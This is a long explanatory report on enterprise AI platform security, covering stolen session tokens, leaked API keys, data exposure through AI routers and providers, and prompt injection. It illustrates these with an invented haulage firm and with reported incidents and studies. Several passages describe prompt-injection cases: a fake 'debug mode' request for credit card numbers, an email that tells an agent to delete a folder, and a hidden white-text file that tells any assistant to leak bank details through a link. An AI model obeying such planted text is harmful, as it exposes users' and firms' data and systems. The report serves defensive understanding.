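# Securing enterprise AI platforms: credentials, prompt injection and data sent to outside models

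## What an enterprise AI platform consists of and how it can be compromised

An enterprise AI platform is the set of assistants, agents, model connections, document indexes and accounts through which an organisation uses artificial intelligence. Assistants answer questions, and agents also take actions such as sending an email or changing a record. Some organisations buy a nearly complete platform, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and Microsoft's other office programs. Others build their own, as the consulting firm McKinsey did with Lilli. Both kinds rely on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model cannot open the organisation's files by itself, so other software collects passages from contracts, emails and earlier conversations and sends them to the model with the user's question as one block of text, called the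 prompt.

An enterprise AI platform can be compromised in three ways. Someone can steal the credentials that give access to it or plant text that the model follows as an instruction, and confidential data can leak through the outside models that the platform calls.

### One request, from login to answer

Calder Freight is an invented haulage firm whose 600 staff use an AI assistant in the browser. Maya, who manages its suppliers, wants to know whether Calder can leave its contract with Brandt, a warehouse company, before March, and what that would cost.

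Maya logs in with a password and a code from her phone. Both are credentials, which prove identity to a system, and requiring more than one kind of proof is called multifactor authentication. After checking them, the service stores a session token in her browser. This piece of data keeps her signed in, and the service now accepts it alone as proof of her identity. No text has reached a model at this point. The company that hosts the assistant sees her login and, a moment later, her question.

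Before sending the question anywhere, the assistant's software puts the system prompt in front of it. The system prompt contains Calder's standing instructions on how the assistant should answer. The software usually adds the earlier part of the conversation too. According to *Securing the Agent* (2026), which describes a design for assistants that serve several separate groups of users, conversation history can accumulate material that crosses security boundaries. If Maya spent the morning asking about a redundancy plan, parts of the plan may be sent with her question about Brandt in the afternoon.

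Next, the platform searches Calder's document index, a store of its files cut into short passages so that software can find the ones closest to a question. The credential used for the search depends on the design. Microsoft limits Copilot's searches to what the signed-in user already has permission to open. A home-built index may instead use one service credential, which belongs to a program and can read everything. *Securing the Agent* points out that retrieval methods rank passages by relevance and ignore authorisation, so a board paper about suing Brandt would rank very high even if Maya had no permission to open it. Maya's search returns the termination clause and a schedule of fees, which go into the prompt. The company that hosts the index can also read them.

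The fees refer to a later amendment, so the assistant looks in Maya's mailbox through a connector, a link that lets it use another system on her behalf. The credential is an access token that the mail system issued when Maya approved the connection. The token's scopes define what its holder may do, such as read mail but not send it. Scopes matter more for an assistant than for an ordinary program because an assistant puts together its own series of calls to other systems from a plain-language request. A token with too wide a scope can open code, documents or operational data that nobody expected the assistant to touch, a risk that *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (2026) describes for software teams. The assistant finds a message from Brandt's account manager and copies it into the prompt. The message comes from outside Calder, which has no control over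 its contents.

Calder runs no model of its own. It sends prompts to inference providers, companies that run models on their servers and answer requests. It reaches them through an AI router, a service that takes requests through one connection and forwards them to many providers. Each request involves two API keys. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service and determines whose account is billed. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the customer presents a key issued by the router, which then picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and passes the reply back. The encrypted connection from Calder ends at the router, which opens a new one to the provider, so the router can read the prompt, the reply and any data from the mailbox.

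So at least two outside companies can now read the Brandt clause and the email, and they may receive them more than once. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical request into eight stages, in which the software calls the model once to plan which tools to use and again with the results. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* explains that providers commonly keep prompts and answers for days, months or indefinitely.

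A firm that buys a finished product has fewer companies to consider, but it should still check which ones handle its data. According to Microsoft's documentation, customer data stays within Microsoft's own service boundary. However, A Guide to Cloud's *Copilot Data Flow Map*, from an independent site and a weaker source, reports that when Copilot uses the Claude model, the prompt goes to Claude's developer, Anthropic, under Microsoft's data protection terms. It adds that an administrator can switch Claude off, so whether a firm's prompts reach Anthropic depends on its settings.

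The reply returns by the same route. The assistant tells Maya that Calder can leave with 90 days' notice and a €40,000 fee, and links to the clause. It also saves the exchange to her history.

### Three failures, and how one leads to another

An infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and files from an infected computer, can take the session token stored on Maya's laptop. The thief then needs neither her password nor her phone, unless the service also checks which device is connecting. Infostealers exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025, according to IBM (2026). Staff who use the same password at home and at work also give attackers a way in. API keys and service credentials are more exposed in one respect, because they aren't tied to a person who could confirm a login with a code sent to a phone, so anyone who has the string can usually use it.

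The second failure is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream and cannot reliably separate them. In direct injection, the attacker types the text. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who tells a financial agent that it is in debug mode and must print the last ten credit card numbers it processed. Injection is indirect when the text is in something the model reads. In another of their examples, which closely resembles Maya's mailbox search, the agent searches for an email and finds one containing a report that the search failed and a request to delete a project folder to clear the cache.

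Indirect prompt injection requires very little of an attacker. In one attack tested in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), the user is well-meaning, and the attacker alters a document in the agent's knowledge base and waits for the agent to read it. The planted text can be invisible to people as long as the model processes it, according to *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of software risks. OWASP's definition of prompt injection has widened since 2023. According to SC Media, OWASP then tied the term closely to jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safety rules. The 2025 version separates direct from indirect injection and covers document search.

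A router can produce a similar result without prompt injection. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) examines an attack in which the model gives a harmless reply and the router changes it before the customer's agent receives it. Inspecting every document and email for planted instructions would not detect this attack, because the tampering happens after the model has replied.

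The third failure, data leaving the platform, doesn't require an attacker. Calder set up its request to send contract terms to a router and an inference provider. This becomes a failure when either company keeps the text longer than it promised or passes it to someone else, or when a thief steals it.

IBM lists what a stolen chatbot login allows: changing outputs, taking data and injecting malicious prompts. A thief can also do these one after another. Suppose a thief signs in with Maya's token. Her history shows which suppliers Calder is negotiating with and where it files the papers. The thief then uses the assistant to save a new file, "Payment terms 2027", in the shared supplier folder, with a line in white type on a white page. The line instructs any assistant that reads it to search the mailbox for bank details and put what it finds into a web link in its answer. When Calder's security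 team discovers the infection, it changes Maya's password and revokes her tokens, which stop working at once, but the file remains in the shared folder.

Three weeks later a colleague in finance asks about payment terms. The index returns the planted passage, the model follows it, and the bank details go to the thief's web server when the browser loads the link. Every credential used in this last step is genuine and belongs to the colleague. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for enterprise agents, starts from this case. Verifying an agent's identity establishes which program is calling but not whether its purpose is legitimate, so KedgeFlow does not count an approval that the agent itself supplies.

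Data sent to an outside model can also expose credentials. People put passwords in emails, and if the assistant copies a password into a prompt, both the router and the provider receive it. A thief inside either company can then steal a credential for Calder's systems.

### Knowing what was there and what happened

Calder could cut this incident short only if it knew which credentials existed and what the assistant had read. To track credentials, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes an inventory that records each connector's owner, login type, data sensitivity, scopes, expiry date and path for rotation, which means replacing a credential and disabling the old one. It also recommends giving each user a separate token instead of using one administrator token for everyone's requests. If stolen, Maya's token would open her mailbox, while a shared administrator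 token could open all 600.

The second depends on logging, the automatic record of what a system did. Ordinary logs may leave out prompts and answers. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes several organisations whose stolen cloud credentials let criminals use the models on Amazon's Bedrock service. None of the victims had turned on full logging, and the default setting recorded neither prompts nor answers, so they could not see what the thieves were doing. By contrast, Copilot stores the prompt, the answer and the citations, and Microsoft gives administrators tools to search them.

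Even that may not be enough for an injected document. Zhang and colleagues would also record the identifier, rank, source and digital fingerprint of every passage that the search returns. With such a log, Calder could find each answer that drew on the planted file and see that the file was new. But a complete log is another copy of the firm's confidential text, in one place, and somebody has to guard it.

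### Why the platform is critical to the organisation

An AI platform reaches the email server, the contract database and any other system it has a connector for, and it keeps a history of what staff asked about them. An attacker with one login to it can therefore get data that would otherwise take several separate break-ins.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security firm ran an autonomous attack program against Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform, in February 2026. More than 70% of McKinsey's roughly 43,000 employees had adopted Lilli, and they sent it over 500,000 prompts a month. Within two hours, and without stealing a credential, the program could read and write the whole production database, which held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files and 3.68 million passages from the document index. Of more than 200 documented interfaces, 22 required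 no login, and one of those copied part of its input straight into a database command, a long-known type of flaw.

The write access is more worrying than the read access because Lilli's system prompts were stored in the same database. A single command could have changed how the assistant answered every consultant in the firm, whereas a planted document affects only the questions that retrieve it. CodeWall did not make such a change, so its warning that nobody would have noticed is untested.

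CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it has a reason to make the case sound alarming. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*, McKinsey confirmed the flaw, said it had fixed it within hours and said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true, since CodeWall's totals describe what it could reach, and CodeWall says it opened only what it needed for proof. Later retellings add little confirmation. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the same totals but describes CodeWall's 95 model configurations as 95 writable system prompts.

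People also act on the platform's answers. Maya will put the €40,000 figure in a recommendation that a director will decide on. If someone had altered the figure, she could have discovered it only by opening the linked clause. IBM's *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026) advises companies to treat identity as critical infrastructure and to make the security of AI platforms a priority. The term here conveys importance, since the legal category of critical infrastructure is narrower.

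### How far to trust the evidence

The evidence about these failures varies widely in strength. Counts of stolen logins rely on criminals' adverts, which do not prove that the logins still work. Measurements of leaked keys are more reliable because researchers can leak their own keys and time the first theft, but the results hold only for the places where they leaked them. Incident reports prove that an attack is possible but are a poor guide to how often it happens, and the victim or a firm with something to sell has usually written them. In controlled tests of injection monitors, the testers know which texts are malicious and can calculate error rates, but real attackers change their wording once a monitor blocks them. Planted secrets give the most direct proof that data has leaked. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports seeding two million prompts with canaries, which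 are fake credentials and links whose use reveals that someone has read the prompt. Use of a canary is strong evidence of a leak, but an unused one may only mean that the thief has not tried it yet. Surveys of staff depend on what people will admit, and traffic records cover only the traffic a vendor happens to see. Contracts and laws set out what a provider must do with a prompt, but providers may not comply. In Moore's test, some appeared to ignore the privacy settings that their customers had chosen.

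## Stolen ChatGPT logins in 2025: what criminal-market data show

IBM counted more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials for sale in 2025. Malware copied these logins from users' computers, not from OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, and usually took the users' other logins too.

### From an infected computer to a stolen account

Infection often begins with a download that the user wants. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, a September 2026 report by the login-system vendor Okta, gives the example of a popular video game with malware added. One machine Okta examined belonged to someone in Israel who had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV containing an infostealer called Remus.

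Criminals also use AI tools as bait. In March 2026 they began setting up fake pages for Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, two command-line coding tools. They manipulated search engines to rank the fake pages above the real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning*. The fake Gemini page showed ordinary-looking installation instructions, but running the suggested command also downloaded an infostealer.

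The malware then reads the files where the browser stores passwords and session tokens. Chrome on Windows keeps saved passwords in a database in the user's folder. Chrome encrypts them, but MITRE ATT&CK's *Credentials from Password Stores*, part of a public catalogue of attack methods, explains that an attacker can query the database and recover the plain text. Session tokens are usually in cookies, small pieces of data that the browser sends back to a website with every request. Google added another layer of encryption to Chrome in 2024, but Okta reports that malware developers quickly found ways round it.

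Next the malware packages what it has found and sends it to a server the criminals control. They call the package a log, which is different from the activity logs a firm keeps of its own systems. In the batch that Okta studied, each log was a folder for one computer, with sub-folders and files for logins, session tokens and API keys. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026) contrasts this with a breach at one company, which gives a thief logins for only one service. A log from Maya's laptop at Calder Freight would hold the session token for her AI assistant, her webmail password and anything else she had saved in her browser.

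Different people usually handle different parts of the trade in stolen logins. KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025), from a firm that monitors criminal markets, describes developers who rent out infostealers and customers who use teams of "traffers" to spread them. The customers sell the logs in bulk, one account at a time, or by subscription, and give some away as advertising. Because there can be thousands of folders to read, buyers search them with software. Okta found one such program with an option to pick out session tokens for AI services.

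To get into an account, the buyer loads the stolen token into an "anti-detect" browser, which has features for avoiding security checks. The buyer also hides their location by connecting through a proxy (an intermediate computer), because some services raise an alarm when an account is used from two distant places in less time than it takes to travel between them.

Some buyers only want free use of a paid model. The security firm eSentire saw a seller renting out shared access to ChatGPT Plus accounts. The news site Infobae reports that between July and September 2026 criminal forums openly offered Claude API keys, cookies from ChatGPT Pro accounts and sessions for the coding tool Cursor, in some cases with a money-back guarantee. The greater worry for an employer is a buyer who reads the conversation history.

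### Why two-factor login does not stop a copied session

Two-factor login checks the user only once, when they sign in. ID.nl's *Duizenden gestolen AI-sessietokens gevonden* compares the session token to a festival hand stamp. Staff check the ticket at the gate and afterwards look only at the stamp, so anyone with a copy of it can get in.

A thief who sends Maya's token with a request never reaches the login page, so the service never asks for the code from her phone.

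Some services use a JSON web token, which carries the user's permissions and a cryptographic signature. Any of the service's servers can verify the signature without checking a central database for the session. OpenAI also encrypts its tokens, according to Okta, but a thief can use a stolen token without reading its contents. Most of the JSON web tokens Okta found lasted between a few minutes and an hour. These short lifetimes offer limited protection because an infostealer can also copy the longer-lived refresh token used to obtain new ones.

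Changing the password may not remove the intruder either, according to Infobae, so the firm has to revoke the session. It can also make copied tokens less useful by accepting connections only from its own network addresses. Device-bound session credentials, a newer defence, tie the token to one computer so that a copy fails elsewhere. Chrome has supported them on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but each website has to add its own support, so most firms need other protections in the meantime.

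### What IBM counted

IBM published its figure on 25 February 2026 in the annual report of X-Force, its threat research and incident response team. The report draws on IBM's own response work, penetration tests (attacks that a client commissions to find weaknesses) and material from the dark web, the hidden sites where criminals trade. IBM counted more than 300,000 ChatGPT "credential sets" advertised on those sites, most of them from infostealer operators. They could belong to fewer people, and the number of accounts that anyone entered is unknown.

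IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) states in its highlights that none of the "posted" credentials were still valid and that they matched infections and leaked collections from 2024 and earlier. This matters more than the headline number, but the press release leaves it out. The release dates the exposure to 2025 and presents the number as a sign that AI platforms now carry the same credential risk as other core business software.

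IBM does not make clear whether "posted" covers all 300,000 credentials or only a sample. Hurley's *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*, published on the trade site IT Brew, reports that IBM's researchers also discussed a seller who had posted examples on forums in February 2025, which is some reason to think it means a sample. If the sentence covers all the credentials, then sellers spent 2025 advertising old thefts, and none of the logins would have opened an account. If it covers only the examples, the share of the 300,000 that still worked is unknown. Neither reading supports the idea that criminals held 300,000 working logins.

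Ryan Anschutz, who leads X-Force's incident response in North America, told Hurley that the volume of advertised credentials was consistent with the previous year. Hurley also cites a reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 2,700 for each advertised credential. That ratio is crude because the credentials may include abandoned accounts and several entries for one person. IBM doesn't provide the share of company accounts that are for sale, which would be more useful to a security manager.

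The figure also misses many stolen logins that open AI accounts. IBM's team searched for stolen logins to Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, Perplexity and Claude as well as ChatGPT, but many people open these services with a Google, Microsoft or Apple account. Someone who clicks "Continue with Google" never creates a separate chatbot password, so the infostealer copies a Google password, and a researcher cannot tell that it also opens an AI account. The same must be true of ChatGPT users who sign in this way. The gap is probably widest for the tools that employers buy, since staff normally reach Copilot through the same Microsoft login as their email.

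Anschutz compares the theft of a chatbot login to business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal secretly has access to a company's mailbox. With a stolen chatbot login, the criminal would watch the prompts and learn what the company is developing. IBM's list of harms also includes altered outputs and injected prompts. The list is a reasonable account of what a working login allows, but IBM's announcement includes no case in which a buyer did any of these things.

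### The 20 million accounts on BreachForums

A far larger number had circulated a year earlier, when a user called emirking wrote on BreachForums, a site for trading stolen data, that they had more than 20 million access codes to OpenAI accounts. The post, dated 6 February 2025, was in Russian that looked machine-translated to KELA. Emirking invited interested readers to get in touch and shared a sample of 30 logins for OpenAI's sign-in page.

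Some early commentary treated a break-in at OpenAI as a serious possibility. Malwarebytes' *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale* considered it unlikely that phishing, which tricks people into typing their passwords into fake pages, could have gathered so many logins. It suggested that, if the claim was true, emirking might have found a way into OpenAI's login system. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence connecting the claim to a compromise of its systems, according to the University of Oxford's notice to staff, *Guidance on recently reported alleged OpenAI data breach*.

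KELA compared the 30 logins in the sample with its store of more than a billion infostealer records and found all of them there. It published the result four days after the post. The logins had come through 14 sources that sell or share logs. Several malware families, including Redline, Lumma and Vidar, had stolen them in infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024. This is good evidence against a break-in, because someone who had copied OpenAI's records would have many logins that no infostealer had collected, and good reason to include some in the sample. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Was Not Breached, Say Researchers* notes that Emirking's only other post on the forum had advertised infostealer logs.

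Those 30 logins can't confirm that emirking held 20 million, because the sample is small and the seller chose it. The post later disappeared from the forum. If emirking did hold 20 million, they would not have needed to break into OpenAI to get them, because old stealer logs circulate in huge collections. Have I Been Pwned's *ALIEN TXTBASE Stealer Logs Data Breach* (2025) records one from the same month that covered 284.1 million accounts across many services. Malwarebytes had considered phishing and a break-in, but not stealer logs, which are the most likely source.

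Oxford told people who could reach its ChatGPT workspace only through the university's single sign-on (one login for many services) that they didn't need to do anything. That was sensible advice about stolen OpenAI passwords, since these users had none. It would not cover stolen session tokens, which infostealer malware can copy however the user logged in.

### Older counts, and why they disagree

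Criminals have traded stolen ChatGPT logins since late 2022, soon after ChatGPT launched, Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike told Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026). In 2023, Group-IB, another security firm, reported that logs on criminal markets contained saved ChatGPT credentials from 101,134 infected devices. Next INpact's *Les données de plus de 100 000 utilisateurs de ChatGPT en vente* gives Group-IB's regional breakdown, with about 41,000 of the devices in Asia and the Pacific, 25,000 in the Middle East and Africa and 17,000 in Europe. Group-IB stressed that infostealers infect whatever devices they can, so the malware's operators had not specifically targeted ChatGPT users.

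That count ran from June 2022 to May 2023. SC Media's *ChatGPT credentials snagged by infostealers on 225K infected devices* (2024) reports a second count, which found at least 225,000 sets of OpenAI credentials between January and October 2023. The two periods overlap by five months, so adding the counts together would include many thefts twice. Group-IB found growth during 2023, from just under 96,000 infected machines in the first five months to more than 130,000 in the next five.

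Group-IB's second count, 22,500 a month, is close to IBM's 2025 average of 25,000 a month, although ChatGPT's audience grew enormously in between. The comparison is loose because different firms collected the figures. Police action may have held the 2025 number down, since IBM mentions takedowns that disrupted parts of the infostealer business that year. If more people signed in through Google or Microsoft, that would also lower the number without making anyone safer.

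KELA collected more than 3 million compromised accounts of OpenAI users in 2024, about ten times IBM's volume for that year, which by Anschutz's account was about the same as in 2025. Both firms may have counted correctly, since KELA's collection includes logs that criminals share freely as well as those they sell, while IBM reports credentials it saw on sale. Neither firm has published enough of its method for an outsider to reconcile the two figures.

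Repeated records explain some of the spread. SOCRadar, which also sells monitoring of criminal markets, found 701,884 ChatGPT and OpenAI user records in logs from 2023. They came from 2,164 IP addresses, or about 324 records per address. A whole office can share one IP address, so there were probably more than 2,164 victims. A report on 2023 could accurately give 2,164, 225,000 or 701,884, depending on the unit and the data collection used.

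Almost everyone who publishes these counts sells a product to address the problem. KELA recommends its own monitoring platform, and IBM's pages on the findings lead to its identity products. This probably affects which number goes in the headline more than how the logins are counted. Still, IBM published the sentence about invalid credentials, and KELA's article argued that an alarming story was wrong. IBM also warns that criminals exaggerate their successes, which can make the scale look larger than it is.

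### Session tokens in 2026

A firm can learn little about stolen sessions from password counts, and stolen sessions let attackers get past two-factor login. Okta examined sessions directly, using a 7-gigabyte batch of logs that someone released for free on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. The logs covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched them for login tokens and checked which had passed their expiry dates by the day of release.

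| Provider | Different tokens | Unexpired on 2 August 2026 | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

The Anthropic row is the clearest evidence about AI accounts, because Anthropic's business is AI. Its tokens turned up on about 7% of the machines, and 29% of those tokens had not expired. The rows for Google, Microsoft and Amazon cover the general login for each company's services. A Google token may open Gemini, but it may equally belong to someone who only reads email. Okta's conclusion that AI-related tokens were present on most of the infected machines seems to depend on counting Google tokens. No other row in the table reaches a third of the machines.

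OpenAI isn't in the table because its tokens have a different, encrypted format. Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens and attributes most of them to OpenAI, but it doesn't say how many machines they came from, so ChatGPT and Claude can't be compared directly.

Some of the unexpired tokens may also have stopped working, because the provider could have ended the session before the token's expiry date. The API keys are better evidence of working credentials. Okta used TruffleHog, a program that searches for leaked secrets, and found 24 keys that were still valid, for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. That is far fewer than the thousands of tokens, but a thief with a single key can run up a large bill if the key's owner has set no spending limit.

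Expired tokens still have some value to criminals. Of the 44,791 JSON web tokens in the batch, which were for AI and other services, 17.7% contained a name, phone number or email address in readable form. These details don't expire with the token, and they link a person to a service they use, which helps criminals write convincing phishing messages.

The batch was a free sample. Sellers give logs away to attract subscribers and may keep the fresher ones for paying customers, in which case the share of unexpired tokens Okta found would be too low for the market as a whole. The 5,871 machines were not chosen at random, so the batch could also be unrepresentative in other ways. The 7% is a share of the infected computers in this batch and does not measure how many Claude users have had a session stolen. Okta also has an interest in the subject, because it sells a product that detects hijacked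 sessions. But it set out its searches and results for each provider, so its claims are easier to check than IBM's single total. Thieves certainly used some sessions of this kind, since Anthropic warned Claude users of hijacked accounts in late August.

SOCRadar's 2026 count is more relevant to employers because SOCRadar looked for work email addresses. According to Infobae, it searched 90 days of logs and found 5,434 records tied to 1,500 different company addresses at 482 companies, 144 of them technology firms. A ChatGPT or OpenAI session appeared at 358 of the 482 companies, which is 74%, not the roughly 90% Infobae gives. Infobae also says that 295 of the companies appeared in active logs during the 90 days, but it doesn't explain when the other 187 were exposed.

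An account registered with a work email address may not belong to the company. Many employees use their work email to sign up for AI services on their own computers, outside their employer's rules, and the account may be a free one that the IT department doesn't know about. It can still hold confidential contracts.

Claude and Gemini barely appear in SOCRadar's results. SOCRadar takes this as a sign of shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use for work without approval, and warns against reading it as proof of better security. Okta's batch gives some support to that view. Hundreds of the infected machines in it had Claude sessions, so people were using Claude, and a search for company email addresses would miss anyone who signed up with a private one.

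### Malware that looks for AI tools

For most of this period infostealers collected AI logins incidentally, because they copied everything in the browser. In February 2026 Anschutz saw no indication that the malware specifically targeted AI desktop applications. Nick Hyatt, an analyst at GuidePoint Security, told Hurley that targeted attacks would come eventually.

On 15 October the security firm Symantec reported on Aoki, an infostealer that first appeared earlier that year. Early versions targeted browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The newest also steals ChatGPT and Claude cookies, settings files from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026). Coding tools are attractive targets because their tokens can give attackers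 access to a company's code and cloud accounts.

Eight days later another firm, Check Point, described an infostealer that it calls Aokigahara, with a component named "aisessions" for AI tools. It is probably the same program, since RBC-Ukraine's *Пароль больше не нужен* reports that Aoki sorts what it steals into a folder called AISessions, and the lists of targets largely match. According to Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*, Check Point found that the malware was deliberately built to collect AI sessions, but it could not confirm that anybody had resold or reused the stolen logins and had seen no attempts at blackmail.

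WardenStealer, a Windows infostealer that criminals rent by subscription, collects login tokens for Claude Code and Codex. The best available count comes from SpyCloud, a company that tracks stolen credentials, which found more than 130,000 infections since August 2026. RBC-Ukraine took that figure from the news site Cyber Press. It counts infected machines, and how many of them had an AI tool installed is unknown. The seller's advert, which promised collection from more than 330 applications, is less trustworthy. Gridinsoft's *WARDEN Stealer* points out that an advert shows what the seller wanted buyers to believe but doesn't prove that every feature works.

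AI tokens are still a small part of the long-established trade in stolen credentials. Gen Digital, a maker of consumer security software, detected infostealers on the devices of more than 3.3 million of its users in the first half of 2026. Some of these programs, including Djinn Stealer for Macs, now search for AI agents' files. This changes what a thief can expect to find in a log of stolen data, even if the number of infections stays the same.

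### What a log can tell one firm

A single log is strong evidence about the machine it came from, though totals drawn from thousands of logs are a poor measure of risk. KELA could trace each of emirking's 30 logins to a particular infection and identify its date, the malware responsible and the other credentials on the same computer. A firm can have logs searched for its own domain in the same way. If Maya's work address turned up beside a ChatGPT login, Calder would have good reason to think that malware had infected a computer she used. It could then compare the infection date with its own records to see how long a thief could have used the account.

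The right response to finding a stolen login is to treat the computer it came from as infected and clean it, in line with the advice in Infobae's report. A password reset alone leaves the malware running, and it will copy the new password too. Clubic's *Sur Telegram, des logs d'infostealers exposent des sessions d'IA* reports that Anthropic gave users similar advice in August, telling them that signing out ends the stolen sessions but does not remove the malware.

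A search for a company's domain can miss stolen logins from employees' home computers, where firms most need the help. Calder's security software may catch an infostealer on a company laptop, but it won't detect one on Maya's home computer, so a stolen log could be Calder's only warning. If Maya had opened her ChatGPT account there with a personal email address and then pasted in the Brandt contract, a search for Calder's domain would not find that account.

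## Credential rotation: what measurements of leaked keys show

Infostealers take data stored in browsers, but many API keys leak because their owners publish them by accident. For example, a developer may paste a key into a program and upload the program to a public site, where anyone who finds the file can use the key. Owners can revoke a key as soon as they discover a leak, or rotate keys on a schedule in case a leak goes unnoticed.

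### Where keys leak

GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked credentials, monitors the public changes that developers upload to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets (API keys, passwords and similar strings) in 2025, up 34% on 2024. That growth rate implies a 2024 total of about 21.4 million, which is lower than the 23.8 million GitGuardian first published because it has since reprocessed its older data with a stricter filter for false alarms. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* quotes the original number, from which the rise would be 21%.

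Leaked secrets for AI services rose 81% to 1,275,105. Part of this rise probably reflects better detection, because GitGuardian added many AI-specific detectors during the year and now identifies keys it would previously have classed as generic. Keys for OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models, were the fastest-growing type.

GitGuardian also reported that 3.2% of the uploads developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public uploads. The monthly rate for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 uploads in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent, since an average of 32 per 1,000 cannot exceed the highest month. The rise and fall is more believable than the exact doubling. Claude Code uploads also contained about twice as many lines for much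 of the year, which could explain most of the gap.

Setup instructions for some AI tools can lead users to leak their keys. Popular guides to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software, tell users to put their API keys in its configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in such files on GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked.

Agents can also leak keys while they run. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined skills, add-ons that teach an agent a task. They found 1,708 security issues in 520 of them, and debug logging caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. A developer makes the skill print its working values, including a key, to check that it runs. The agent's software passes everything the skill prints to the model, so the key becomes part of the prompt and is sent wherever the prompt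 is sent.

Websites expose keys that a search of the source code would miss. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the pages of about 10 million websites as a browser receives them and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. Developers often keep a key out of the source code, but the tool that packages the site for publication copies it into a file that every visitor downloads. The count is a minimum because the researchers tested only 14 of the 557 kinds of credential they detected.

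Once public, a key can spread through datasets for training AI models. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes how Truffle Security ran its program TruffleHog over the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, including 11,496 keys for AI providers. Most had leaked somewhere else first, and dataset builders had collected them along with public code and web pages. Someone pasted one key into a ChatGPT conversation that ended up in a chat-log dataset, and the key spread to 1,131 datasets.

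Ayrey estimates that thieves could run up at least $920,000 a year in charges on the 742 OpenAI and 26 Anthropic keys, assuming a default spending limit of $100 a month for each key. This isn't a true minimum, because a limit is the most an account can spend, and some of these accounts may have no money in them. The count of working keys is much more reliable, because Truffle Security tested each one with the service that issued it.

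### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian has twice retested a set of leaked secrets that it confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% did a year later. The 64% covers only the secrets GitGuardian had confirmed, although its headline applies the figure to all secrets leaked in 2022.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) covers 10,616 keys for Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that had surfaced since August 2022. All of them worked when the firm first found them, and 88% still worked on 10 August 2026. The median age was five years among keys whose creation date the firm could read.

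In 86% of those cases the account user had no newer key, and Truffle Security concludes that nobody had rotated the old one. That is weak evidence of how often owners rotate keys in general, because the group excludes owners who replaced a key and deleted the old one. Many of the keys that still work belong to accounts that nobody uses. The median account spent three cents in July 2026, although 50 accounts spent more than $1,000.

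Many leaked keys keep working long after their owners are warned. AWS detects some leaked keys, tells the owner and restricts what the key can do. Of the 7,590 working user keys that Truffle Security examined, 929 carried this restriction, and AWS had applied 112 of those restrictions at least three years earlier. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the websites in their study. Within two weeks the number of exposed keys fell by 50%, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Many owners had taken the key off the page without revoking it, so anyone with a saved copy of the page could still use it. About six months later, 660 of the original 1,175 working keys remained active.

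Owners leave leaked keys in place partly because they don't know what revoking them will break. GitGuardian describes credentials copied into build systems, software packages and files shared with suppliers. It measured this copying after Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through malicious code packages and collected secrets from infected machines. Across 6,943 machines, each working secret appeared in about eight places on average. Revoking a key makes every copy useless, which is far more practical than deleting them one by one.

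### How soon thieves use them

Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that the security firm Clutch left decoy AWS keys on code-sharing sites, package libraries and forums to measure how soon someone would misuse them. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest times from a similar test by another firm, Cybenari.

| Where the key leaked | Clutch: first use | Cybenari: fastest use |
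|---|---|---|
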